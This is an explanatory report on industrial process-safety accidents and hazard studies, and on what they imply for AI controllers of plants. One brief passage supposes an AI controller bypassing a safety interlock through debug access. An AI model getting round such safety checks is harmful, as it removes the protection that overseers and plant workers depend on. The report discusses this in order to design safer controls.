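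### What the Geismar hazard analyses saw and left undone

Williams reviewed the 2001 valve project only after the plant was running with the new valves. The reviewers answered on a checklist that the valves did not need to be locked open. A process hazard analysis the same year predicted a minor upset if someone closed the propane valves at the wrong time.

The 2006 PHA came much closer. The team saw that the reboilers might not have enough pressure relief and recommended locking open at least one propane valve on each, which would have kept a path to the column's relief valve. Williams used devices called car seals to lock valves in position. The team's facilitator wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time, which would have made the recommendation routine. Because one was an idle spare, following it meant leaving that reboiler full of propane, which is unusual for a spare.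 CSB thinks this probably explains why Williams sealed open only the outlet valve of the running reboiler, which had to be open anyway, left the spare shut, and marked the recommendation complete in January 2010.

In 2008, an outside engineer checking the plant's relief valves described how heat from the water side could make liquid in a closed shell expand, which is almost exactly what happened in 2013. The engineer emailed Williams two options, to lock the valves open or to install more relief protection. Williams took no separate action because it expected the 2006 recommendation to fix the problem.

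The 2011 PHA team relied on the tracking system instead of looking at the valves. It listed car seals on both reboilers as a safeguard, rated a rupture "improbable" and asked for a corrected drawing. In 2012, the employee who kept the engineering records noticed that the list of car seals covered only the reboiler in service, and added a note to the drawing saying so. Despite the note, Williams closed the 2011 recommendation as well.

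### Martinez: a flow meter in the wrong place

CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) gives two causes for the overheating that burst a heater tube at Marathon's renewable diesel plant on November 19, 2023. An open valve was diverting much of the flow around the heater. Plates also covered the air inlets of two of the four lit burners, so some of their fuel rose unburned and caught fire among the tubes in the upper part of the heater (afterburning).

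The valve belonged to a startup line that carried hydrogen to the heater while the unit warmed up. Martinez Renewables' *30-Day Follow-Up Notification Report Form*, which contains the company's investigation, explains that hydrogen could enter through either of two valves, A or B. CSB's chronology begins with the opening of both. Once renewable diesel began to circulate, the open valve B gave it a second route to the reactor, around the heater. Pushing liquid over the high points on the route through the heater took 22 psi, but the open route created only 11.2 psi of back pressure, so much of the diesel bypassed the heater.

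The flow meter was upstream of the point where the routes divided, so it counted diesel that never reached the heater. The low-flow interlock would have cut the burners if the measured flow had stayed below 4,000 barrels a day for three seconds. In the last two hours, the meter showed between 12,000 and 18,000.

The tube temperatures gave better information. The company's investigation records these readings and responses:

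| Time | Reading or alarm | What operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 4:32 p.m. | Diesel pumps trip and flow stops; tubes later spend about 20 minutes above their design temperature | Restored hydrogen flow at 5:35, which cooled the tubes |
| 10:45 p.m. | Heater trips after tube temperatures rise by about 15 °F a minute | Relit four burners between 11:11 and 11:19 |
| 11:37 p.m. | Two tube temperature alarms | Added diesel flow, as the alarm guide advised |
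| 11:47 p.m. | More tube alarms, with temperatures rising by about 30 °F a minute | Raised diesel flow to 15,000 and then 17,000 barrels a day |
| 12:01 a.m. | Temperatures still rising | Started a compressor to add hydrogen |
| 12:16 a.m. | Temperatures still rising | Raised diesel flow to 18,000 barrels a day |
| 12:20 a.m. | Temperatures still rising | Sent a field operator to turn off two burners |
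| 12:21 a.m. | Tube ruptures | Evacuated, depressurized the unit and fought the fire |

The operators spent nearly all of the 44 minutes between the first of the late-night alarms and the rupture trying to cool the tubes. This was a reasonable response to the alarms as Marathon had set them up. CSB found that the heater had no adequate safe operating limit, with an alarm, to alert operators that the tubes had passed their design temperature and that it was time to stop troubleshooting. The metal reached 1,710 °F, against a design temperature of 1,120 °F (the company gives 1,100 °F). At 30 °F a minute, it would have passed 1,120 °F about 20 minutes before that peak.

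Staff could have shut the heater down from the control room at any time, but the field operator was standing next to it when the tube burst. The operator suffered third-degree burns to more than 80% of the body. The fire caused about $350 million in damage, and the unit did not restart for a year.

Earlier that evening, restoring the flow had brought the tubes back below 400 °F within about 25 minutes, which may have encouraged the crew to try it again. This time they increased the measured flow by half, but the tubes kept getting hotter. This meant that either the flow was not reaching the tubes or something was heating them abnormally. Both were true, and either one was a good reason to shut the heater down. A controller could detect that the tubes were getting hotter despite the higher measured flow, and shut the heater down, without knowing which valve was open.

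CSB treats the diverted flow as one of the two causes, while the company concludes that it "contributed but did not cause the tube rupture". The company reasons that low flow alone should damage the tubes nearest the flames, and the damage was all in the upper section. The location of the damage is good evidence for afterburning, but it doesn't show that the upper tubes would have burst even with full flow to cool them.

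Afterburning also came from a bad combination. Two days before the fire, workers had covered the air inlets of six idle burners to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions. A covered burner is dangerous to light, but the crew lit two without removing the covers. The company's remedies include adding a step for removing covers to the startup procedure and tying the fuel valve shut whenever a cover is on.

The company's computer models illustrate the risk of verifying a controller against a model of the plant. A simplified hydraulic model predicted that about 90% of the diesel would go to the heater, because it did not properly account for changes in pipe elevation. A heat balance based on temperatures recorded in the last hour indicated that most of the diesel had bypassed the heater. A verifier that used the hydraulic model as its world model could have approved the open valve as nearly harmless.

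### Monaca: the wrong valve, then the right one

Shell's plant in Monaca makes ethylene by heating ethane in seven furnaces. The hot product, called cracked gas, flows to a shared quench tower that cools it. On the way, coke collects in a large vertical pipe called a coke trap. In 2025 Shell decided to clean all seven traps for the first time since the plant opened in 2022. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarizes the final report that CSB released that September. To clean the trap on Furnace 5, Shell isolated the furnace from the tower by closing two motor-operated valves in series. According to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026), the cleaning ended on June 3, and Furnaces 1 to 4 were back in production by then. The tower therefore contained flammable gas when Shell began returning Furnace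 5 to service the next day.

Shell gave the job of opening the first valve to a process control engineer who had never done it and had limited knowledge of the process. Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a blog post about CSB's findings, has the most detailed account of the error. The safety system's screen showed three valves whose tags differed only in the last digit (511, 512 and 513). The engineer meant to open the tower-side valve, near the bottom of the screen. But entering debug mode refreshed the screen and scrolled it back to the top, where the furnace-side valve was, and the engineer opened that one instead.

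An alarm sounded when the valve began to move. Operators acknowledged it and did nothing more, because they were expecting a valve to open and the alarm's description was almost identical to the one for the intended valve. The tower-side valve then opened as well. Gas flowed backwards from the tower into the firebox of Furnace 5, where the pilots were lit, and ignited about six minutes after the mistaken command. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026) reports that 641 pounds of gas had collected.

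The explosion broke open a wall of the firebox and caused an estimated $95 million in damage. Nobody was hurt, but 15 employees evacuated and rescuers freed a contractor from an elevator beside the furnace. Bureaucracy Times reports that Shell had not cleared people from the area because it did not regard the work as a startup or an abnormal situation. Shell therefore did not apply this startup precaution, even though the furnace was returning to service.

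The following truth table applies while Furnace 5 has lit pilots and no product flowing toward the tower:

| Furnace-side valve | Tower-side valve | Path for gas from the tower | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Blocked twice | Yes, this is the isolated state |
| Closed | Open | Blocked by the furnace-side valve | Yes, this is the intended next state |
| Open | Closed | Blocked by the tower-side valve | Yes for backflow, although out of sequence |
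| Open | Open | Open | No |

Either valve may be open as long as the other is closed. A static operating envelope cannot express this rule because it limits each reading separately. Let x₁ and x₂ be the valve positions, with 0 for closed and 1 for open. Each valve may take either value, so the separate limits are 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and all four rows satisfy them. Excluding only the last row, where both valves are open, requires a condition on both valves together, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

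The table also shows that the mistaken command moved the furnace from the first row to the third, where one closed valve still held back the gas. The path opened only when the tower-side valve opened, and the engineer had meant to open that valve all along. A controller that carried out the steps without confirming the result of each one could open the path the same way, with a last command that matched the procedure exactly.

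### Administrative and engineered controls

Safety engineers rank protections by how much they depend on people. The best option is a design that removes the hazard, followed by passive barriers and then by active devices such as relief valves and interlocks. Administrative controls, such as procedures, training, warning signs and car seals, come last because they work only if someone does the right thing. The protections above them are often called engineered controls.

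Shell relied on 11 controls to prevent backflow at Monaca, all of them administrative. According to gHale, each depended on managers and workers knowing and following Shell's policies. Bureaucracy Times describes two administrative safeguards that Shell counted on in an earlier risk analysis. One was for operators to respond to a high-methane alarm, but the alarm was suppressed on the day of the accident. The other was a startup procedure that the crew was not using.

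The number of controls, 11, is a poor measure of how strong the protection was. CSB's Geismar report cites generic CCPS figures, which assume that a relief valve fails one time in 100 when needed and a car seal one time in ten. If each of Shell's 11 controls failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all 11 would fail together once in 100 billion attempts. By Bureaucracy Times' count, Shell had done essentially the same isolation and return 19 times without an explosion, and the 20th attempt destroyed part of a furnace. The controls were evidently not independent. A person who misunderstands which valve is moving can defeat several of them at once.

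Those 19 successes were also weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, 19 attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in seven.

Selas Linde North America, which licensed the furnace technology, had supplied backflow controls that worked through a panel near the furnace. Shell had not set up the panel for removing double isolation, the state in which both valves are closed. Bureaucracy Times reports that the licensor's original design included a set of keys that workers had to use in order, which would have prevented them from opening the wrong valve. The design also included an automatic function to close the furnace-side valve when it detected conditions associated with backflow.

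Shell's PHA had identified backflow as a potentially fatal explosion scenario, but according to Bureaucracy Times, the team concluded that adding engineered controls would be "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction". That conclusion is hard to defend. Even if only one return to service in 1,000 ended like this one, the expected property loss would be $95,000 per return to service, before counting any deaths. Programming and testing a rule for two valves that the safety system already operated would presumably have cost less than the expected loss from a few returns to service.

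Williams had been less aware of its choice at Geismar. The American Petroleum Institute's industry standard at the time allowed either a relief device or an administrative control for a valve that could shut in a vessel, although it cautioned that administrative control might not be appropriate if the pressure could get high enough. The 2014 edition requires a relief device where the pressure could exceed what the design code allows, but CSB found that another passage, on liquids expanding with heat, still let companies rely on procedures. After the accident, Williams put a relief valve on the shell of each reboiler.

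OSHA's fines were probably too small to affect either company's decisions. The penalties for Geismar came to $36,000 after Williams contested one of them. *Shell Cracker Blast* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that OSHA's fine for Monaca was $26,480.

### What an interlock could have done

A rule about valve positions suits an interlock well, because the logic is short and needs no judgment. The harder part is knowing the positions:

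| | Dangerous combination | Did the control system know the valve positions? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geismar | Hot water open, propane side closed | Apparently not, since CSB inferred the opening from the water flow | Relief valve on each reboiler |
| Martinez | Diesel circulating, startup valve B open | No | Remove valve B, add check valves to the startup line, and fit valve A with a position indicator and alarm |
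| Monaca | Both isolation valves open, pilots lit, no flow toward the tower | Yes, and it sounded an alarm | Logic that keeps the tower-side valve closed if the furnace-side valve is open |

The interlock at Monaca needed no new sensor. An electronic interlock at Geismar or Martinez would have needed position switches on manual valves, though a mechanical one could have worked without them. At Geismar, for example, a key that opened the hot water valves could have stayed trapped until a worker locked a propane valve open.

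The reasons for having no interlock also differed. Williams did not recognize the hazard when it added the valves, and later believed it had dealt with the problem. Shell recognized the hazard and decided that procedures were enough. Marathon's investigation found that the Martinez PHA had included the misaligned valve but not its consequence. CSB adds that Marathon had looked for this type of flow diversion after a similar accident in 2018 at another of its refineries, but had missed this one.

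Interlocks can fairly be criticized for reducing flexibility, because extra valves often exist to give operators more choices. Monaca's rule cannot apply all the time, since a producing furnace needs both valves open to send its gas to the tower. The interlock therefore has to account for the operating mode, or check for a condition that makes the open path safe, such as a steady flow toward the tower. Shell's licensor had provided controls for some modes, but they did not cover double isolation. Each additional mode requires more logic to write and test, and a faulty position switch could stop a correct startup.

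Maintenance is harder to accommodate because technicians sometimes need to move valves outside the normal sequence, which a debug mode lets them do. An engineer could repeat the 2025 error if Shell's new logic does not apply in that mode, but if it always applies, nobody can open both valves for a test while the furnace is down. One compromise would be to allow the test only when the tower contains no flammable gas. Shell's other change, which lets operators move the valves from the local panel, should reduce the need for process control engineers to override the safety system.

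At Geismar, safety and flexibility conflicted less. A relief valve on the shell lets operators isolate the reboiler at any time and protects it whichever valve they open first. Locking the spare reboiler open to the column, as the 2006 team recommended, would have kept the relief path open but left a large amount of unneeded propane in the reboiler. A blind in the pipe would have kept the propane out more reliably than a closed valve, but workers would have had to remove it before each switch. Martinez planned to give up a little flexibility by removing valve B, which would leave valve A as the only way to feed hydrogen into the startup line.

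CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommends an engineered control against backflow in every mode of furnace operation. It also recommends that Shell review the cracking unit's process hazard analysis for hazards that have only administrative controls. If such a hazard could cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, the report recommends adding an engineered control or adopting an inherently safer design.

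### Commands from software

The mistaken command at Monaca went through the plant's control and safety systems, without anyone turning a valve by hand. Commands from an AI controller would take much the same route. The software would not lose its place when a screen refreshed, but it could still send a command to tag 511 instead of 513, or act on incorrect information about which valves were open.

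An interlock in that logic blocks the instruction whoever sends it, so it would protect against an AI controller's errors as well as an engineer's, but only if the controller cannot bypass it. Giving the controller the debug access that the engineer had would remove much of the protection. The interlock should also run separately from the controller and get the valve positions independently. Otherwise, an error in the controller's information about the plant would affect the interlock too.

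A controller would have had to ask someone in the field to move or check the hand-operated valves at Geismar and Martinez, and then rely on the answer. At Martinez it would also have received the same normal flow reading as the operators. If its instructions had included the alarm guide, it would probably have added more diesel, as they did.

CSB records that Marathon has since added continuous monitoring for oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane to the heater, which can help a controller detect poor combustion. The new alarm on valve A sounds if the valve is open in "Oil Mode", the company's name for running with liquid circulating. The alarm applies a mode-dependent rule to a single valve, but an operator still has to close the valve.

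## Hazard studies that follow the procedure step by step

Williams, Marathon and Shell had all carried out process hazard analyses of the equipment that later failed. At Superior, none of the reverse-flow scenarios in the cracker's study covered startup or shutdown. This is partly because an ordinary HAZOP follows the pipes on a drawing, which doesn't show the order in which operators act. Some companies therefore add a study that follows the written procedure. ExxonMobil has used its version, the Transient Operation HAZOP, at most of its plants.

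### What a drawing leaves out

In an ordinary HAZOP, the team divides the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram into nodes, such as a vessel or a stretch of pipe with one function. For each node, the team combines guide words with process variables into deviations like "more level" or "reverse flow", then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. On a continuous plant, these are deviations from steady running. "No flow" in a feed line is a fault at full production but the correct condition early in a startup. The team considers a skipped step only if someone thinks of it as a cause of a deviation.

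Hazards that depend on the order of steps are even easier to miss. Bridges and Marshall give the example of a reactor with a steam valve and a feed valve. Opening the steam valve first could overheat the reactor and start a runaway decomposition. Both valves end up open in either order, so the final line-up looks the same on the drawing.

Many teams try to cover this by adding "deviations during startup" as a topic at each node. Bridges and Marshall say that this catches only a fraction of the scenarios, because the team is still thinking about continuous operation. By their account, the HAZOP team at Texas City decided that the tower's high-level switch was not critical, partly because an operator on rounds would see a high level in the sight glass. But the glass was unreadable, and crews routinely overfilled the tower. Bridges and Marshall think a study of the startup steps would probably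 have identified the switch as critical, which is plausible, though they had the benefit of hindsight.

### ExxonMobil's method

Ostrowski and Keim set out the method in Chemical Processing. OSHA requires companies to revalidate a process hazard analysis at least every five years, but engineers find much less after two or three HAZOPs of the same unit. ExxonMobil therefore schedules the procedural study after the second round, and also uses it when planning turnarounds. This is a sensible use of engineers' time, but a new unit might go through several startups before anyone studies its procedures step by step.

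The study team preferably includes two operators from different shifts who know how crews actually do the job. A process engineer follows each step on the drawings. An environmental engineer attends part of the time, because startups and shutdowns often involve flaring.

A small group first screens the unit's tasks for those that could cause a sudden release. The full team then revises the list after reading incident reports and employees' concerns. It also asks about risky jobs that nobody has written down, a question that might have brought up the reboiler switch at Geismar. For each procedure on the list, the team works as follows:

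1. Read the whole procedure for faults of format, such as steps that don't begin with an action verb.
2. Split it into sequences of related steps, and ask whether a deficiency in each sequence could lead to a serious outcome. If not, mark the margin and go on.
3. If so, ask the same question about every step in the sequence.
4. Examine each step that could, using the team's experience and a list of 20 guide words.
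5. Decide whether a written instruction is the best control, or whether the step needs new equipment or automation.

Four of the guide words show how they differ from "more" and "less":

| Guide word | What the team asks |
|---|---|
| Who | How many people does the step need, and is it clear which of them does what? |
| What | Does the procedure state the aim of these steps, so that the crew can adapt? Is a step missing, such as purging a flare line? |
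| When | Does the timing or order matter, especially if different crews are working on connected equipment? |
| How long | Does the duration matter, as it does for purging? |

The team pays extra attention to existing warnings, each of which must state the hazard, how to avoid it and what happens if the operator ignores it. The team also spends two to four hours walking through the unit, checking labels and the arrangement of valves that operators must open or close in a critical order.

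By the time Ostrowski and Keim wrote their article, more than 90% of ExxonMobil's manufacturing sites had completed a first study. In late 2008 the company analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 studies, or roughly 44 per study. Some studies recommended new hardware or software as well as better instructions. Ostrowski and Keim do not say how many of the findings were serious, how many the earlier HAZOPs had missed or how many the sites acted on. They also don't report whether accidents fell, so the count shows that the procedures had many faults but not that the studies made the plants safer.

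The explosion at ExxonMobil's Torrance refinery shows a limit of the method. The company had no procedure for staying in standby, so there were no steps to review. The team could have found the gap by asking about undocumented practices, but only if someone regarded standby as a risky activity in its own right.

### Two guide words or seven

Hazard studies of procedures predate hazard studies of drawings. According to Bridges and Marshall, the chemical company ICI started studying procedures in the 1960s by asking what happens if an operator skips a step or performs it wrong. It later divided these two errors into seven guide words: skip, part of, more, less, out of sequence, as well as, and other than. "As well as" covers an extra action alongside the correct one, such as a shortcut. Some teams add "missing", for a step that the procedure should contain but doesn't.

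Bridges led a study of this kind at Phillips 66 in Pasadena, Texas, where an explosion in 1989 had killed 23 workers. The team applied the seven words to about 700 steps in two and a half weeks of meetings, or less than nine minutes a step at 40 hours a week.

For most hazardous procedures, Bridges and Marshall now prefer the two original questions, and they keep the full set for steps where a mistake could be catastrophic. For simple tasks, they use a general discussion of what could go wrong. The two-question version depends more on the leader, who has to remember that "performed wrong" includes doing the step too early, too fast or on the wrong valve.

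Their worked example is a procedure for losing cooling water at a unit that reacts olefins using hydrofluoric acid. Step 2 told operators to close the olefin feed valves, and step 3 told them to stop the pump feeding those valves. Closing the valves while the pump was running could damage its seal and start a fire. The operators already stopped the pump first, and the team recommended correcting the written order. An AI controller that followed the written procedure literally would have closed the valves with the pump still running.

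This study is mainly used to find what protects the plant when somebody departs from the procedure, whereas ExxonMobil's is meant to improve the procedure itself. Bridges and Marshall put the chance of a mistake above 1 in 100 in ordinary work, and as high as 1 in 10 per task when people are tired, out of practice or hurrying to restart. They advise rewriting any procedure that is less than 90% accurate before studying it. Rewriting it first matters because a study of departures can overlook a procedure that is itself dangerous, as Superior's was.

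They also advise against analysing steps that begin with "check" or "verify", because these appear in the worksheet as safeguards for other steps. This saves time, but it can leave several rows relying on one check that nobody has examined.

### The claim that ordinary studies find 5 to 10 percent

Bridges and Marshall say that the usual studies find only about 5 to 10% of the accident scenarios for startup, shutdown and online maintenance, but they give no data or source for the figure. In the same abstract, they say these studies miss "perhaps 70%", which would mean that the studies find 30%. In *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes* (2011), Bridges and Clark had put the missed share at 60 to 80%.

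Reading the larger figure as industry-wide doesn't resolve the inconsistency, because Bridges and Marshall apply the 70% to the ordinary studies alone. It would otherwise be a possible explanation, since the average plant would miss 72 to 76% of these scenarios if 80% of plants missed 90 to 95% of them and the other 20% missed none.

*Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA* (Bridges and Bridges, 2020) provides the nearest thing to evidence. At an ethylene plant in Jubail, Saudi Arabia, a team spent 14 days on an ordinary HAZOP and then five days reviewing procedures. The procedure review produced 42 of the 115 safety-critical recommendations. At a larger olefins unit, a procedure review produced 130 of 282.

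These counts do not measure the 5 to 10% figure. It would hold in the ethylene study only if two to five of the other 73 recommendations concerned startup, shutdown or online maintenance, and the paper does not give that number. Counting recommendations is also different from counting scenarios, and neither kind of study can count the scenarios that both missed.

All three papers have authors from the consultancy that sells these studies. Bridges and Bridges also credit the procedure reviews with 50 to 80% of the total risk reduction, valued at about $200 million at the ethylene plant, but these are the consultancy's own estimates. More persuasive evidence comes from Phillips, where the team found that 7% of the relief valves were too small for accidents that could happen only during startup. It seems fair to conclude that procedure reviews find serious hazards that ordinary HAZOPs miss,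 but not to say what percentage of the risk reduction they provide.

### Five steps for lighting a fired heater

The example below applies three deviations to a simplified procedure for lighting a heater: a step is omitted, done out of order or ended too soon. A real procedure has many more steps, and its purge times depend on the heater.

| Step | Deviation | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
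| 1. Start flow through the tubes | Omitted | Tubes overheat and may burst | Low-flow interlock that cuts the fuel |
| | Out of order: after lighting | Cool fluid meets overheated metal | Tube flow as a permissive for lighting |
| | Too short | Some tubes have no steady flow yet | Flow meter on each set of tubes |
| 2. Close the fuel valves and test for leaks | Omitted | Gas enters the firebox before ignition | Closed valves as a permissive for the purge |
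| | Out of order: after the purge | Gas leaks in again behind the purge | Purge timer that starts only with the valves closed |
| | Too short | A small leak goes unnoticed | Pressure test of fixed length |
| 3. Purge the firebox with air | Omitted | Leftover gas explodes at ignition | Interlock that blocks ignition |
| | Out of order: before a failed lighting attempt | Gas from that attempt remains | New purge required after each failure |
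| | Too short | A pocket of gas remains | Timer, airflow measurement and gas test |
| 4. Light the pilot and confirm its flame | Omitted | Main gas collects unburned | Flame detector that blocks the main fuel |
| | Out of order: after opening the main fuel | The collected gas ignites at once | The same flame detector |
| | Too short | An unstable pilot goes out | Steady flame required for a set time |
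| 5. Open the main fuel and heat slowly | Omitted | The heater stays cold, mainly an operating problem | Low-temperature alarm |
| | Out of order: before the purge | Gas fills the firebox | Main fuel blocked until steps 3 and 4 are complete |
| | Too short | Rapid heating stresses the tubes | Limit on the rate of temperature rise |

An explosion that killed one employee at Ashland Oil in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, closely matches the second row of step 4. After a two-week turnaround, a lead operator and two very inexperienced helpers were lighting a crude oil heater. Bridges and Marshall report that a large amount of fuel gas entered the heater before the pilot was lit. The crew had bypassed safety shutdown features and had not checked that the firebox was free of gas.

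The flame detector appears twice in the table, and a single bypass disables it in both places. *Startup/restart or shutdown operations* (2020), a bulletin from the French government's accident database, ARIA, describes such a bypass at a French steel plant in October 2016. A shift foreman was trying to restart a gas boiler after a long shutdown. On the tenth attempt, the foreman disabled the flame sensors on two burners so that a failure to detect a flame would not send the boiler back to its ventilation phase. About 90 cubic metres of propane had collected by the time the third burner lit, and the boiler exploded.

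The table needs a fourth deviation, "as well as", to describe what the foreman did, because none of its three covers an extra action such as disabling a sensor. It also needs a fifth, "missing", for the covered burners at Martinez, where the startup procedure had no step for removing the covers.

### Whether the law requires it

OSHA's process safety standard requires a PHA to address "the hazards of the process". Bridges and Marshall argue that this covers every operating mode because the text makes no exception. In the standard's non-mandatory Appendix C, OSHA says that a PHA needs to address both routine and non-routine activities. The standard therefore strongly implies, but does not explicitly state, that a PHA must cover startup and shutdown.

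Regulators have cited several companies for leaving human error or non-routine operation out of their hazard analyses. In 1990, before the standard existed, OSHA cited Phillips under the general duty to protect workers, partly for failing to analyse human error in normal and emergency operation. In 1992 it cited another company whose process hazard analyses (PHAs) left out board operator error and improper isolation of equipment. In the clearest case, Kentucky's safety agency cited Ashland because its PHA covered only normal operation and left out startup after a turnaround, emergency operations and both kinds of shutdown. Ashland agreed in a settlement to rewrite its procedures and redo its PHAs with an analysis of departures from the steps. The settlement bound Ashland but did not test the agency's reading of the rule.

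CSB also said after the Bayer explosion that teams should analyse procedures step by step when a task depends heavily on operators' decisions. Bridges and Marshall quote a similar statement from the Environmental Protection Agency, and report that Contra Costa County, California, expressly requires PHAs of procedures. They wrote in 2016 that OSHA was considering a hazard alert on the subject. In its Superior report six years later, CSB was still asking OSHA for guidance.

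The federal rule does not say how to cover these modes, even on the strictest reading. A company could add "deviations during startup" to each node and consider the requirement met, and Bridges and Bridges say most companies do this.

A French circular of May 10, 2010, which ARIA quotes, is more explicit. It says that risk analysis covers "all possible operating modes of an installation, including the transitional phases", as well as foreseeable interventions and degraded operation. It calls for deeper analysis where the hazards are greater.

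### Language models that draft HAZOPs

Recent work uses large language models to speed up the ordinary HAZOP. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same plant drawing and compared their worksheets with one by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. Today's models are far stronger, so the validity figures are out of date, but the gap between the two scores is still a reason to be cautious about judging a worksheet by its similarity to an expert one.

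Liang and Sin's *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (2026) reports a workflow that drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They use expert judgment to assess the rows because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues also had experts review a model's study of a portable water production system.

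*ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes the most ambitious project. AI agents designed an ammonia plant and wrote its HAZOP, with 16 nodes and 72 scenarios, as a text file linked to the rest of the design. If someone changes a drawing, automatic checks can flag the HAZOP for review. A separate agent planted 12 faults without seeing the rules behind the checks. The checks identified four and missed the other eight, including a pressure let-down valve that would fail open. No human HAZOP team has reviewed the study.

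All four projects appear to start from the equipment, and none reports applying guide words to the steps of a startup procedure. Other tools read procedures, but for different purposes. *Identifying ambiguity and potential violations in standard operating procedures* presents software that flags steps that are unclear or that operators are likely to depart from. PTQ (2026), a refining magazine, describes AI that converts old procedures into structured text for experts to check.

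PTQ's example of unclear wording comes from Superior, where the procedure required operators to keep the regenerator pressure "a couple of pounds higher" than the reactor pressure. Employees disagreed about whether this set only a minimum difference or also a maximum. A language tool could flag that ambiguity, but detecting that the instruction had the pressures backwards would require knowledge of how a cracker works.

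*An Automated System for Batch Hazard and Operability Studies*, by Palmer and Chung, predates these models but is the closest match to an automated procedure study. It describes CHECKOP, a program for batch plants, which make product in separate lots. CHECKOP takes a description of the plant and a procedure written in a formal notation. It removes or moves steps, works out the resulting state of each valve, pump and vessel, and applies rules to detect hazards. In one example, a seven-step procedure fills a reactor to 30%. The first step is to open a valve upstream of the pump. If the operator skips it, no liquid reaches the reactor and the procedure never finishes.

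Automation helps because the number of possible errors grows quickly with the length of the procedure. In a procedure with seven steps, there are seven ways to omit one step and 21 ways to move one earlier. With 100 steps, there are 4,950 ways to move one earlier, far too many to review in a meeting. But CHECKOP can recognise only the hazards that its rules and equipment models cover.

### What a specification can take from these studies

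A completed worksheet lists the steps whose order matters, what happens if each goes wrong and what is supposed to prevent it. The worksheet is much closer to what an AI controller needs than a table of safe operating limits is, and many of its rows already resemble permissives.

Most rows lack numbers, however. A controller cannot use "purge too short" until somebody supplies a time and an airflow, which the guide word "how long" does not provide. The best findings in Bridges and Bridges do include figures. At the Jubail ethylene plant, two refrigeration systems had to be filled with vapour to 2.5 and 12 bar above atmospheric pressure before any liquid went in. Otherwise the liquid could chill the steel to −40 or −89 °C, and the steel becomes brittle below −29 °C. The team recommended automatic valves that would hold back the liquid until several pressure transmitters agreed. The startup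 procedure for the plant's acetylene reactors called for heating by only 1 °C every five minutes. Operators changed the setpoints by hand, and there was no adequate safeguard to stop a runaway reaction if they went too fast.

The format of the worksheets is also a problem because they are written as prose for engineers, with several conditions in one cell and the same valve under different names. CHECKOP's notation avoids this by giving each item a fixed name and each wait a measurable end condition, such as a level reading of 30%. Somebody first has to translate the procedure into this notation, and a mistake in the translation would carry through to every result.

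Some safeguards rely on human senses and would be lost if a controller ran the procedure. In the cooling-water example from Bridges and Marshall, one safeguard against a feed valve left open is that the field operator may hear liquid flowing through it. A controller would need a flow meter there, and according to the worksheet, the existing one is probably not sensitive enough for small flows.

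## Automated startup sequences and attempts to verify them

To turn a procedure into software, engineers must define exact conditions for starting and finishing each step, and an action to take if the step fails. Batch plants have long run such programs, and some refineries and continuous chemical plants now use them for startups and changes of feed.

### States, steps and permissives

The main standard for batch plants is ISA-88, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers. ISA's 2010 edition gives a reference set of states for an automated procedure, in an annex that is guidance and not a requirement. E Tech Group's *Understanding S88 States*, a blog post by a company that builds control systems, lists the usual ones. A procedure begins in the idle state, and five commands move it on:

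| Command | State while it takes effect | Final or resting state | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Running | Complete | The normal steps run to the end |
| Pause | Pausing | Paused | The program stops at the next suitable point in its normal steps |
| Hold | Holding | Held | Separate steps bring the equipment to a known condition, from which the procedure can restart |
| Stop | Stopping | Stopped | The procedure ends early in a controlled way |
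| Abort | Aborting | Aborted | The procedure ends faster, with less control |

These states describe the program's progress more than the plant's condition. For example, "Held" means that the holding steps have finished, but the equipment may not be safe to leave as it is.

ISA-88 fits continuous plants poorly, so ISA formed a second committee in 2010. The committee published its work, ISA-106, as technical reports in 2013 and 2017 and then as a standard. ISA (2023) covers startup, shutdown, abnormal situations, hold steps and changes of feed or product, and describes two styles of program. A sequence-based program translates the written procedure into a list of commands. A state-based program covers the whole cycle from startup through running to shutdown and back.

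Morgan, who works for the control system vendor Siemens, explains the state-based style in *Automating procedures in the continuous process*. The program is always in exactly one state. A reset forces it into "stopped", with valves closed and pumps off. It moves to "ready to start" once the permissives are true, and to "starting" when it receives a command. A serious fault sends it to a fault state, where it waits for a recovery command. The recovery steps might flush a pipe or drain off poor product before another attempt.

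Within a sequence, let step i have a permissive pᵢ, a completion test cᵢ and a time limit Lᵢ, and let t be the time since the step began. The program then applies these rules in order:

1. If there is a fault, or t > Lᵢ, go to the hold state for step i.
2. If cᵢ and pᵢ₊₁ are both true, go to step i + 1.
3. Otherwise, stay in step i.

Here is how the parts might look for heating a reactor, with invented figures:

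| Part | Heating a reactor from 20 to 80 °C |
|---|---|
| Permissive | Feed valves confirmed closed, cooling water available, two temperature sensors in agreement |
| Action | Raise the temperature by 20 °C an hour |
| Completion test | Both sensors between 78 and 82 °C for ten minutes |
| Time limit | Five hours |
| Hold state | Heating off and cooling available, for up to eight hours |

Written procedures leave the completion test vague more often than any other part. Without this test, the program cannot check whether a command worked and continues as if it had. At Monaca, the second valve therefore opened while the wrong first valve was open.

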